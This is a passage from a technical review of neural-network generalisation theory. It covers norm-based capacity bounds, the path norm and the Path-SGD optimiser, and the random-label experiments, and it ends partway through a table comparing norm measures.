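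This comparison holds G fixed, but the two norms are on different scales. If a layer has 100 units, each with norm 1, its per-unit norm is 1 but its overall norm is 10. In a network with two such layers, the product of the overall norms is 100 times the product of the per-unit norms, and the two bounds are equal. The width-free bound is therefore an advantage only if the overall norm stays small as the network widens, which requires most units to have small weights.

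### Why the width and depth factors are real

An upper bound may be loose, so Neyshabur and colleagues also constructed networks to show how much capacity these classes have. The inputs are the 2^D corners of a hypercube, the points whose D coordinates are each +1 or −1. The network has one hidden unit per corner, which outputs 1 at that corner and 0 at the others. For D = 2, the unit for the corner (1, 1) is max(x_1 + x_2 − 1, 0). Each unit's outgoing weight, +1 or −1, sets the label of its corner, so the network can produce every labelling of the m = 2^D corners with a margin of 1.

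Apart from the offsets, which affect only factors of D, the layer product of this network is

D^(1/p) · m^(1/p + 1/q)

With overall l_2 control, a layer product of m√D is enough to shatter m points. Since D is only log₂ m, a layer product of G can shatter almost G points. The upper bound corresponds to about G² examples, so the two results differ in the power of G, and the paper says that the upper bound can probably be improved. The upper bound is also the same for overall and per-unit l_1 control, although the overall limit is stricter.

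The results agree closely on width. Under a per-unit l_2 limit, a ReLU unit can be replaced by H identical copies whose outputs the next unit averages with weights of 1/H. This changes neither the function nor the largest norm in the copied layer. But the averaging unit has an l_2 norm of √(H/H²) = 1/√H, so 100 copies divide the layer product by 10. Each further layer allows another reduction by the same factor, for a total reduction of H^((d−2)/2), compared with the H^((d−1)/2) in the upper bound.

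With enough copies, a network of depth three or more can shatter any number of points while its layer product is arbitrarily small. A per-unit l_2 limit therefore does not bound capacity unless one also limits the width. The same holds for every p and q with 1/p + 1/q < 1. Under overall l_2 control, the copies raise the norm of their own layer by a factor of √H, so the product does not shrink. The negative result does not extend to networks of depth two. Cho and Saul had shown in 2009 that per-unit l_2 control at that depth amounts to using a particular kernel, which gives a bound that does not depend on the width.

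The squared norm of a network is the sum of its squared layer norms, so if every layer has an overall l_2 norm of 4, the norm of the whole network at depth d is 4√d. This grows from 8.9 at depth 5 to 12.6 at depth 10, while the product of the layer norms, 4^d, grows from 1,024 to about a million. The hypercube construction shatters nearly as many points as that product. If only the overall norm is known, the number of examples needed must therefore grow exponentially with depth, as long as the typical layer has a norm above 1. Limiting the sum of all absolute weights instead does not avoid this exponential growth.

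### When the class is convex

In the matrix problems that inspired the programme, replacing a limit on rank with a limit on the trace norm made the set of allowed matrices convex. Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether limiting the weights of networks of unlimited width likewise makes the class of functions they can compute convex. A class of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Even when the class is convex, the training loss of a network with two or more layers is not convex in the weights.

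Their sufficient condition is

1/q ≤ (1 − 1/p) / (d − 1)

To see where it comes from, take two networks whose layers all have norm N, and place them side by side without connections between them. Each of the d − 1 hidden layers now has norm 2^(1/q)·N. The new output unit gives weight one half to each network, so its norm is 2^(1/p − 1)·N. The layer product of the combined network is the old one multiplied by

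2^((d−1)/q + 1/p − 1)

and the condition says exactly that this exponent is not positive. With weight decay at depth two, the hidden layer grows by √2 and the output layer shrinks by √2, so the product stays the same. At depth three there are two growing layers and only one that shrinks.

| Limit on the weights | p, q | Factor in the bound at depth 3, width 100 | Convexity condition at depth 2 | Convexity condition at depth 3 |
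|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall l_1 | 1, 1 | 4 | fails | fails |
| Overall l_2 (weight decay) | 2, 2 | 4 | holds | fails |
| Overall l_3 | 3, 3 | 86 | holds | holds |
| Per-unit l_2 | 2, ∞ | 400 | holds | holds |
| Per-unit l_1 | 1, ∞ | 4 | holds | holds |

A capacity bound that does not depend on the width requires 1/q ≥ 1 − 1/p, and convexity requires 1/q ≤ (1 − 1/p)/(d − 1), where d is the depth. Beyond depth two, both can hold only if 1 − 1/p = 0, so p = 1 and 1/q = 0, which is per-unit l_1 control. At depth two, both hold whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. This includes weight decay and explains why weight decay leads to the convex neural network of 2005.

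The condition is only sufficient, so a class that fails it may still be convex. For weight decay, Ongie and Parhi (2026) prove non-convexity in *Representation Costs in Data Science* for networks of depth greater than two with at least two inputs and two outputs. They consider the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent each function, and show that the functions for which this sum is below a given bound do not form a convex set. Suitably rescaled, the smallest sum behaves like a norm except that it violates the triangle inequality.

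Per-unit l_1 control also has drawbacks. Copying a unit does not raise the per-unit norm, so one can turn the network into a tree with the same norm by giving every unit its own copy of everything below it. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that limiting the norm therefore does not encourage units to share features, although sharing is one of the supposed advantages of deep networks. As with the convex neural network, convexity does not make learning fast. If a certain problem about short vectors in lattices is as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient algorithm can learn the depth-two class once the layer product grows slightly faster than the number of inputs.

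The paper left open whether adding depth can keep lowering the layer product needed to represent a function. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, show that with per-unit l_1 control and a single input, a network of any greater depth lowers it by at most a factor of 2 compared with depth two. Their example is a sawtooth function made by applying a triangular function to its own output ten times. It has 1,023 kinks, so a two-layer network needs at least 1,023 hidden units to represent it, while a deep network can do so with three units per hidden layer. But the layer product must be at least about a million at every depth. Depth helps more with several inputs, since some functions with an infinite norm at depth two have a finite norm at depth three.

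### Removing the exponential factor in depth

Even with the layer product fixed, the 2015 bound contains a factor of 2^(d−1). A chain of single ReLU units gives reason to doubt that this factor reflects real capacity. The first unit receives the inputs, and each later unit receives only the output of the one before it. If the weights along the chain are positive, the later units only rescale the first unit's output, so a chain of any depth has the same capacity as one unit.

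Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro could remove the factor under per-unit l_1 control for activations that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent. They showed that their induction could not remove it for the ReLU. Suppose two functions take the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three training inputs. Half their difference is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which a ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). When the random signs are (−1, −1, 1), both original functions have zero correlation with them, but the new function's correlation is 0.5 in absolute value. Adding the new function raises the Rademacher complexity by 1/12, so a layer can increase complexity even when its weights are limited to 1.

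Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way round this. For overall l_2 control within each layer, with G the product of the layer norms, they prove

R_m ≤ G · X · ( √(2 · ln 2 · d) + 1 ) / √m

At depth 10, the factor falls from 512 to 4.7. Their proof also removes layers one at a time and also loses a factor of 2 for each, but it does so inside a logarithm. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality bounds m·R_m by (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(λS), where S is the best agreement with the random signs. Removing all the layers inside the exponential produces a factor of 2^d, whose logarithm is only d·ln 2. The full bound on m·R_m is then

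d·ln 2/λ + λG²X²m/2 + GX√m

Choosing λ to balance the first two terms gives the √d factor. Bounding the l_1 norm of each unit's weights gives a similar factor, √(d + 1 + ln D) for D inputs. Nakhleh and Nowak recover this rate for ReLU networks, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) still relies on it for networks of arbitrary width.

Under stronger assumptions, Golowich and colleagues also removed depth from the formula entirely. Let Γ be a lower bound on the product of the layers' spectral norms (a matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value). They assume that G and the ratio G/Γ both stay bounded however deep the network is. The overall l_2 norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the two are equal only if the matrix has rank 1. If G/Γ is 10, then in at least one of the first 100 layers the overall norm is at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.02, times the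 spectral norm, so that layer is close to rank 1. Replacing it by a matrix of rank 1 barely changes the function. The layer then passes on only a single number, so the later layers together compute a function of one variable with limited slope. Such functions add little complexity, however many layers compute them.

The resulting bound is of order G·X·√(ln(G/Γ))/m^(1/4), apart from factors logarithmic in m. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples, instead of the four times a square root would require. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since G is at least 2^d if every layer has a norm of 2 or more. Even layers that pass non-negative signals on unchanged can violate it. A 100 × 100 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but an overall l_2 norm of 10, so ten such layers give G = 10^10.

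They also prove that a bound must generally depend on the product of the layers' norms if nothing else is known about the layers. Spectral norms alone cannot give a bound that is independent of the width, and later bounds combine them with other quantities.

### Sharper bounds since 2017

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, replaced the √d by a quantity that often stops growing. For each layer, take the ratio of its spectral norm to its overall l_2 norm. Let r_k be the product of the first k ratios, with r_0 = 1. The bound is

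R_m ≤ 15 · G · X · √( r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(d−1) ) / √m

If every ratio is one half, the sum is below 2 at any depth. The bound still depends explicitly on depth only if nearly all the early layers are close to rank 1. The gain is mostly theoretical. With ratios of one half, the constant of 15 makes this bound larger than the 2017 one until the network has about 300 layers. G is also then 2^d times the product of the spectral norms, so depth can still have a large effect through G.

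*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) weakens the assumptions instead. It limits the overall l_2 norm of only the first layer and the spectral norms of the rest, and its bound does not depend on the width. But in the simpler class on which the proof builds, the number of examples needed grows exponentially in B²/ε², where B is the limit on the norm and ε is the desired accuracy.

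For networks with one hidden layer, the most recent improvement comes from measuring the weights' distance from their initial values rather than from zero. A wide network starts with many random weights, so its norm can be large before training begins. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) combines distance from initialisation with the path norm, a relative of the per-unit norms. Its bounds grow only logarithmically with width, and matching lower bounds show that the complexity estimate is right up to a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, the generalisation bounds stay below 1 even for networks with far more weights than examples.

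### From a class of networks to a trained network

All the norm bounds above imply that any network with small enough norms will generalise if it fits the data with a good margin. They do not show that training ends at such a network.

For the equation w1 + 2·w2 = 5, a bound for linear predictors with an l_2 norm of at most √5 applies to the solution that gradient descent reaches from (0, 0), but not to the one it reaches from (3, −1). The bound remains true from either starting point, but it does not predict which solution gradient descent will find.

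One can still apply the theorems after training. Golowich and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to prove the bound simultaneously for limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A trained network with a layer product of 700 then gets the guarantee for the limit of 1,024, with slightly lower confidence. The bound therefore applies to any network whose norms one can measure. But explaining why networks generalise also requires explaining why the measured norms are small, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that theory cannot yet calculate the norms that training will produce.

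Some results address both the training algorithm and the capacity of the networks in restricted settings. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) analyses gradient descent together with the Rademacher complexity of networks whose weights lie near their initial values. Its complexity bound avoids the factor exponential in depth that appeared in earlier work of this type. It remains open whether a similar estimate holds when the width is only polylogarithmic (bounded by a power of a logarithm).

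## 2015 and 2016: the path norm and the Path-SGD optimiser

If the optimiser determines which solution a network reaches, one can try to design an optimiser whose solutions generalise well. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) proposed one for ReLU networks. It uses the path norm, a measure of weight size that Neyshabur and colleagues had introduced that year in their paper on norm-based capacity control.

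### The geometry behind a gradient step

The gradient predicts how the loss will change, but the prediction is reliable only close to the current weights. A step therefore has to balance the predicted decrease against the distance moved. Gradient descent measures this distance in the l_2 norm:

w_new = the w that minimises η·⟨∇L, w⟩ + ½‖w − w_old‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the usual update, w_new = w_old − η·∇L. Methods of this kind are called steepest descent methods, and each norm gives a different one.

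For the equation w1 + 2·w2 = 5, the loss has slopes of −5 and −10 at (0, 0). Among moves of l_2 length 1, the one along (1, 2) lowers the loss fastest, at a rate of 11.2, compared with 10 for changing w2 alone. Among moves of l_1 length 1, the one along (1, 2) achieves a rate of only 8.3, so changing w2 alone is best. This is why gradient descent from zero reached (1, 2) and greedy coordinate descent reached (0, 2.5).

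For convex problems, the number of steps that gradient descent needs also depends on the l_2 norm of the solution. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro argued that the geometry of the optimiser should match the inductive bias that makes learning succeed. Training would then be faster, and its implicit regularisation might also be better.

### Why rescaling disturbs gradient descent

Rescaling a ReLU unit (multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c) leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the l_2 distances between weight settings. Gradient descent can therefore behave differently on two networks that compute the same function.

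The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. For the input 1 and positive u, the output is u·v, so the weights (u, v) = (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give an output of 1. Suppose the step size is 1 and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1, so raising the output slightly lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is −v in u and −u in v.

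From (1, 1), both weights increase by 1, and the output becomes 2 · 2 = 4. From (10, 0.1), u increases by 0.1 and v by 10, so the weights become (10.1, 10.1) and the output rises to 102.01. The small weight gets the large step because its slope is proportional to the other weight.

A smaller step size does not solve the problem if a network contains both kinds of unit. With a step size of 0.01, the output of the unit at (10, 0.1) doubles to about 2, while that of the unit at (1, 1) rises only to 1.02. The two units contributed equally before the step, but one now contributes about twice as much as the other, so the network computes a different function from the one it would have reached with balanced weights.

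Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro call a network balanced if the incoming weights of each unit have roughly the same norm. They trained a large network on MNIST from a balanced random start, and then from the same start with its units randomly rescaled. Both runs began with the same function, but SGD reduced the training loss far more slowly from the unbalanced start.

### The path norm

A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each hidden layer. Its value is the product of the weights along it. The path norm is the l_p norm of the list of all path values:

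φ_p(w) = ( Σ over paths |w_1 · w_2 · … · w_d|^p )^(1/p)

where w_1 to w_d are the d weights on a path. Rescaling a unit does not change any path value, because a path through the unit contains one incoming weight, multiplied by c, and one outgoing weight, divided by c.

For example, a network could have two hidden units with incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 1), and an output unit with incoming weights (1, 2). The products of the weights along its four paths are 3, 4, 0 and 2, so its l_2 path norm is √(3² + 4² + 0² + 2²) = √29 ≈ 5.39.

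The choice of this norm came from practice. Limiting the l_2 norm of the weights entering each unit, known as max-norm regularisation, had worked well for ReLU networks, apparently better than weight decay. The largest per-unit norm does change under rescaling, however, so Neyshabur and colleagues looked for its minimum over all rescalings of the same network. For a layered network of depth d with one output, they proved that

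φ_p(w) = min over rescalings of (largest per-unit l_p norm)^d

The proof has two parts.

1. The path norm is never larger than the right-hand side. One can write φ_p^p as nested sums, one for each layer. If no unit has an incoming norm above M, each sum contributes a factor of at most M^p, so φ_p is at most M^d. This holds for every rescaling, because rescaling does not change φ_p.
2. Some rescaling reaches this value. Starting with the first hidden layer, divide each unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Every hidden unit then has norm 1, and the norm of the output unit equals the path norm. Rescaling whole layers spreads this evenly, so that every unit has norm φ_p^(1/d).

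In the example, the first hidden unit's weights become (0.6, 0.8), the second's stay at (0, 1), and the output weights become (5, 2), with norm √29. Spreading the scale over two layers gives every unit a norm of 2.32, whose square is 5.39. (If all the weights entering a unit are zero, rescaling can only approach the minimum.)

Listing the paths is impractical because a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 4,000 units and 10 outputs has about 125 billion paths, but only 19 million weights. The norm can be computed with a single forward pass in which every weight w is replaced by |w|^p and every input is set to 1. The norm is the p-th root of the summed outputs. In the small example with p = 2, the hidden units output 25 and 1, and the network outputs 1 · 25 + 4 · 1 = 29.

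The equality with the per-unit norm holds only when all paths have the same length, so it fails for networks with connections that skip layers. For p = 1, these networks still have a capacity bound that does not depend on width. The Path-SGD experiments used only p = 2, for which the 2015 capacity results rule out such a bound beyond depth two. The theory therefore gave little reason to expect a low l_2 path norm to guarantee generalisation in the networks tested.

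### Deriving the update

Exact steepest descent would measure a step by how much it changes the path values. With π(w) for the list of path values, the new weights would minimise

η·⟨∇L, w⟩ + ½‖π(w) − π(w_old)‖_p²

This is hard to solve, because every path value is a product of several unknown weights. Path-SGD instead finds the best value for each weight with the others held fixed, and then changes all the weights at once.

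If only the weight w_e changes, a path through it changes by the change in w_e times the product of the other weights on the path. All other paths stay the same. The squared distance is therefore (w_e − w_e,old)² · γ_e, where

γ_e = ( Σ over paths through e of |product of the other weights|^p )^(2/p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

w_e,new = w_e,old − (η/γ_e) · ∂L/∂w_e

This is gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, smaller for weights whose paths are otherwise strong.

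For p = 2, γ_e is the sum of the squared values of the partial paths from the inputs to the start of the connection, multiplied by the same sum for the partial paths from its end to the outputs. One forward and one backward pass compute both sums for every connection. The two passes take about as long as processing one extra training example, so a mini-batch of 100 takes roughly 1% longer.

In the one-unit network, γ for each weight is the square of the other weight. From (10, 0.1), u increases by 0.1/0.1² = 10 and v by 10/10² = 0.1, so the weights become (20, 0.2) and the output is 4. From (1, 1), both values of γ are 1, so the weights become (2, 2) and the output is again 4. Changing either weight alone would raise the output to 2, but changing both at once raises it to 4, which shows the effect of the approximation.

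Any ReLU network computes the same function after one multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant c and divides its outgoing weights by c.

1. For an incoming weight, the slope of the loss is divided by c, because the same change in the weight now has 1/c of its former effect.
2. Every path through this weight also contains one outgoing weight of the unit, which is smaller by a factor of c. So γ_e is divided by c².
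3. The step is the slope divided by γ_e, so it is multiplied by c²/c = c. The old weight was also c times as large, so the new weight is c times what it would have been without rescaling.
4. For an outgoing weight, the same argument applies with 1/c in place of c. For all other weights, the factors cancel and nothing changes.

After one step the two networks are still rescaled versions of each other, and by induction they remain so throughout training. (The proof printed in the Path-SGD paper omits the factor 1/c in the slope, but the theorem is correct.) Ordinary gradient descent does not preserve this relationship, because its step on an incoming weight is divided by c when it should be multiplied by c. With c = 10, the step is 100 times too small for incoming weights and 100 times too large for outgoing ones.

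### Experiments on image classification

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro compared Path-SGD with SGD and AdaGrad, which adapts each weight's step size to its past gradients. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Street View House Numbers. The training sets had between 50,000 and 73,257 images, and each mini-batch had 100. They ran every comparison with and without dropout.

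For the balanced start, they drew the weights into each unit from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of incoming connections. For the unbalanced start, they took the same weights and picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times. Each time, they multiplied the unit's incoming weights by 10c and divided its outgoing weights by 10c, with c drawn from a log-normal distribution.

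SGD and AdaGrad did much worse from the unbalanced initialisation, with errors often too high to fit on the plots. Path-SGD produced the same curves from both initialisations, as the theorem implies.

When training started from balanced weights without dropout, Path-SGD often reached a given loss or error sooner, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower. On CIFAR-100, however, SGD generalised slightly better. With dropout, Path-SGD converged much faster on every dataset except MNIST, and the paper reports that it also generalised better.

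Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro attributed the lower test errors to implicit regularisation, because differences remained even when the training error was zero. In their 2017 summary with Tomioka, they wrote that changing the optimiser can improve generalisation "even if actual optimization quality is not affected". The experiments do not establish this.

Two runs with zero training error can be at different stages of optimisation, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. Test error can change as the loss falls. A faster optimiser is further along after the same number of passes through the data, so part of its advantage in test error may come from speed. The 2014 experiments avoided this problem with a modified loss that could reach zero.

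The experimenters also chose the step size for speed, trying powers of ten on each dataset and picking the one that reached its minimum validation error fastest. A different step size might have given SGD a lower final test error. The paper reports no repeated runs, so small differences such as the one on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance.

The paper also does not compare the path norms of the trained networks. If Path-SGD generalised better because it found solutions with a small path norm, its networks should have had lower path norms than those trained with SGD. The runs from unbalanced initialisations provide the clearest evidence that geometry matters, since they differed from the balanced runs only in parametrisation. But SGD also had a high training error in the unbalanced runs, so they mainly show that it failed to optimise.

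### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weights at every step. Written out over time, it is a deep feed-forward network in which many connections share one weight. Small errors in a shared weight compound. Over 750 steps, a recurrent weight of 1.01 multiplies a signal by about 1,700, while a weight of 0.99 multiplies it by about 0.0005. This makes recurrent ReLU networks hard to train, because the ReLU puts no upper limit on the signal.

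Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, adapted Path-SGD to shared weights. A unit must have the same rescaling factor at every time step, so fewer rescalings are possible. The number that divides the gradient has two parts. The first is the sum of the γ values of all the connections that share the weight. The second accounts for paths that use the same weight more than once, and computing it can take several times as much work as computing the ordinary gradient. In a test on word prediction, leaving out the second part made almost no difference. The update without it is still invariant to every allowed rescaling, so the remaining experiments used only the first part.

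One test was the adding problem, in which a network reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and has to output the sum of two marked ones. Always answering 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.167. On sequences of 750 numbers, a plain ReLU network with 100 units trained with Path-SGD solved the problem. The same kind of network trained with SGD did no better than always answering 1, and neither did a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a more complex recurrent design that is easier to train. Path-SGD also failed on sequences of 1,000 numbers.

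| Test | ReLU network, ordinary optimiser | ReLU network, path-normalised | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel at a time (error) | 7.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Penn Treebank text (bits per character) | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Wikipedia text (bits per character) | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.52 |

Path normalisation closed more than half of the gap to the LSTM on both language tasks. The adding problem is evidence of better optimisation, because the other methods failed to learn the task at all. On MNIST, SGD diverged in nine of ten runs, and the 7.1% figure comes from the one that did not. The language results are not a clean test of Path-SGD either, because the experimenters saved time by passing the path-normalised gradients to Adam, which divides each gradient by an average of its recent size. This division largely cancels any constant factor, so path normalisation could help mainly through changes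 in γ during training.

### A common framework with batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, another method for speeding up training introduced in 2015, subtracts the mini-batch mean from each unit's weighted sum and divides the result by the mini-batch standard deviation. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) showed in *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* that batch normalisation and Path-SGD are special cases of one scheme.

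The scheme gives every unit a complexity γ, defined by γ² = wᵀRw, where w is the vector of the unit's incoming weights and R is a matrix. If R is the diagonal matrix of the γ² values of the units that feed into this one, the unit's γ² is the squared path norm up to that unit. If R is the covariance matrix of those units' outputs, the unit's γ² is the variance of the weighted sum, which batch normalisation controls.

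Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4), and the two units feeding it each have complexity 1 and outputs with variance 1. The path measure is 9 + 16 = 25 whatever the data. The variance of the unit's weighted input is 25 + 24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outputs, so it ranges from 1 if the outputs move in exactly opposite directions to 49 if they always move together. The path norm does not account for how signals reinforce or cancel each other on real inputs.

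One way to use γ is to write the weights as w̃/γ̃, where γ̃ is the complexity computed from w̃, and train w̃. This keeps every hidden unit's complexity at 1. The other is to take approximate steepest descent steps with respect to the total complexity of the output units.

| Matrix R | What γ² measures | Method that normalises units | Method that uses steepest descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, from the complexities of earlier units | Squared path values | Path normalisation | Path-SGD |
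| Covariance of the incoming signals | Variance of the weighted sum | Batch normalisation | No established name |
| Second moments of the incoming signals | Mean square of the weighted sum | No established name | Diagonal natural gradient |

The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the network's predictions, and the diagonal version approximates this measure separately for each weight. One can also mix a data-dependent matrix with the path norm's matrix in any proportion.

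The steepest descent methods are invariant to rescaling for every choice in the table, but SGD on a normalised network is not. Doubling a unit's weights w̃ leaves the function unchanged, because the normalisation removes the factor. But it halves the gradient, so each SGD step changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. The paper contains no training experiments, so it does not show whether full invariance gives better results than batch normalisation.

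Neyshabur and colleagues also examined whether rescaling is the only continuous change of weights that leaves a ReLU network's function the same. The path values of a network with W weights and h hidden units generally have W − h degrees of freedom, and rescaling accounts for the other h. For example, a network with 10 weights and 4 hidden units has 8 paths but only 6 degrees of freedom. If the inputs activate the paths in sufficiently varied ways, rescaling is the only such change. A unit that never activates is an exception, since its outgoing weights can change freely without affecting the function.

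### Later tests and limited adoption

In *G-SGD*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) propose an optimiser that accounts for the dependence between paths. If two inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs, there are four path values, but any three non-zero ones determine the fourth. Path-SGD treats all four as separate. G-SGD selects W − h independent paths, takes gradient steps on their values, and converts the result back into weights.

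Meng and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with five hidden layers of 64 units. They chose the best step size for each optimiser and averaged five runs. Path-SGD matched or beat SGD in both training loss and test accuracy, and G-SGD did better still. These results support the original finding that Path-SGD can help, but because training loss and test accuracy improved together, they do not distinguish faster optimisation from better regularisation either.

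Path-SGD did not become a standard optimiser, and neither its inventors nor Meng and colleagues explain why. One likely reason is that common initialisation schemes already produce balanced networks, for which insensitivity to rescaling matters less. Another is the spread of residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output through a connection with a fixed weight, so rescaling is possible only inside each block. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, which fit this second explanation, G-SGD lowered the error of a 34-layer network without such connections from 36.4% to 30.7%, but that of a residual network only from 28.6% to 27.7%.

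Large-scale evidence for Path-SGD was also missing. The 2015 paper and the 2017 summary both say that it should help in large-scale training of very deep convolutional networks, but neither tests this. The amount of computation is a less convincing explanation. Meng and colleagues describe the gradient of the path norm as computationally demanding, but the Path-SGD update adds only about as much computation as one extra example per mini-batch.

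## 2017: testing which complexity measures track generalisation

Path-SGD was based on the idea that networks with a small path norm generalise well, but its inventors did not report the path norms of the networks they trained. In 2017, Neyshabur and three co-authors tested the idea directly by measuring several norms on trained networks and comparing them with test error. By then, Zhang and colleagues had made generalisation harder to explain with an experiment on random labels.

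### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, first with the original labels and then with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. A random label has no connection with its image, so no method can predict the labels of new images with more than about 10% accuracy.

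| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

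These runs used no weight decay and no altered copies of the images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted the settings for the task. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

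If a bound on the generalisation error holds for every distribution of data and depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the optimiser, it has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the Inception network's generalisation error is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least about 0.9. It therefore can't explain why the same network's generalisation error is only 14 points with true labels. This rules out explanations based on the VC dimension of the whole hypothesis class or on its Rademacher complexity, which must be close to 1 if the class can fit random labels. It also rules out uniform stability, which limits how much a trained predictor can change when one training example changes, whatever the labels are.

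A network does not have to be very large to memorise labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any n labels on inputs with d entries. The first d weights project each input onto a line, so that every example becomes a different number. Each hidden unit subtracts its own offset from that number and applies a ReLU. If three examples project to 1, 2 and 3 and the offsets are 0, 1 and 2, the first example activates one unit, the second two and the third all three. The outgoing weights can therefore be set one at a time, because each new unit corrects one example without changing the output for the earlier ones. To fit the labels 5, 0 and 5, the first outgoing weight must be 5. The second must then be −10, because 2·5 − 10 = 0, and the third must be 10, because 3·5 − 2·10 + 10 = 5.

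The near-zero training error on random labels also counts against the idea that gradient descent can reach only a small, low-capacity part of the hypothesis class. If the reachable functions had low capacity, that error would have to be high, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Training may still find a simple function when the labels allow it and a complicated one when they do not. To detect this, a complexity measure has to depend on the particular network that training produced.

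The table also contains evidence that architecture matters. The Inception network and the three-hidden-layer network have similar numbers of weights, and SGD fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly with each. Yet their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 percentage points. A preference for small weights could explain this only if small weights meant something different in the two architectures.

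### Two requirements and three phenomena

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, set two requirements for a complexity measure. A low value must guarantee generalisation, and the networks that people train in practice must have low values. The second requirement depends on the data as well as the optimiser, because an optimiser that favours low complexity helps only if some low-complexity network fits the data.

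They also listed three observations that a good measure should account for:

1. The same architecture generalises after training on true labels but not after training on random ones. Complexity should be much lower with true labels.
2. Test error can fall as a network gets wider, even after training error has reached zero. Complexity should fall too.
3. Different optimisers, or different settings of one optimiser, can reach zero training error and still differ in test error. Among such solutions, lower complexity should go with lower test error.

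Sterkenburg and colleagues object that recent explanations often fail the first requirement. They argue that learning theory connects generalisation with the capacity of a class, whereas a norm is a property of a single function, and that calling a small norm "simple" does not supply a theorem connecting it with generalisation. Norm-based capacity bounds answer this objection in principle, because they bound the capacity of the class of all networks with a norm below a given value. But Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, evaluated the best Rademacher bounds for ReLU networks on networks trained with SGD on real data, and found that the bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore used the capacity formulas only to compare networks with one another, and called them a "very crude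 yardstick".

### Why norms need a margin

Dividing all of a network's weights by 10 does not change its classifications, so a network with zero training error can have an arbitrarily small norm. The cross-entropy loss does depend on the scale of the weights, but it never reaches zero. The weights therefore keep growing after the network has fitted every example, and their final norm depends mostly on when training stopped.

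With two labels, for example, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin z is ln(1 + e^(−z)). A loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 requires 9.2. A two-layer network can double its margins by multiplying every weight by √2, which also doubles the product of its layer norms. Longer training can double this product without changing any classification, but the product divided by the margin stays the same.

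Neyshabur and colleagues therefore divided every norm by the margin. With several labels, the margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The smallest margin in the training set depends too much on a few unusual images, so they used the value below which 5% of the training margins fall. Other percentages between 0.1% and 10% gave almost the same pattern.

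They compared four norms. The last column of the table gives each norm's value for the small network used earlier, with incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 1) for the hidden units and (1, 2) for the output unit.

| Measure | Quantity to divide by the squared margin | Other factors in the capacity bound at depth d | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 norm | Product of the layers' squared l_2 norms | 4^d | 130 |
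| l_1 path norm | Square of the sum of absolute path values | 4^d | 81 |
| l_2 path norm | Sum of squared path values | 4^d and the width of every layer | 29 |
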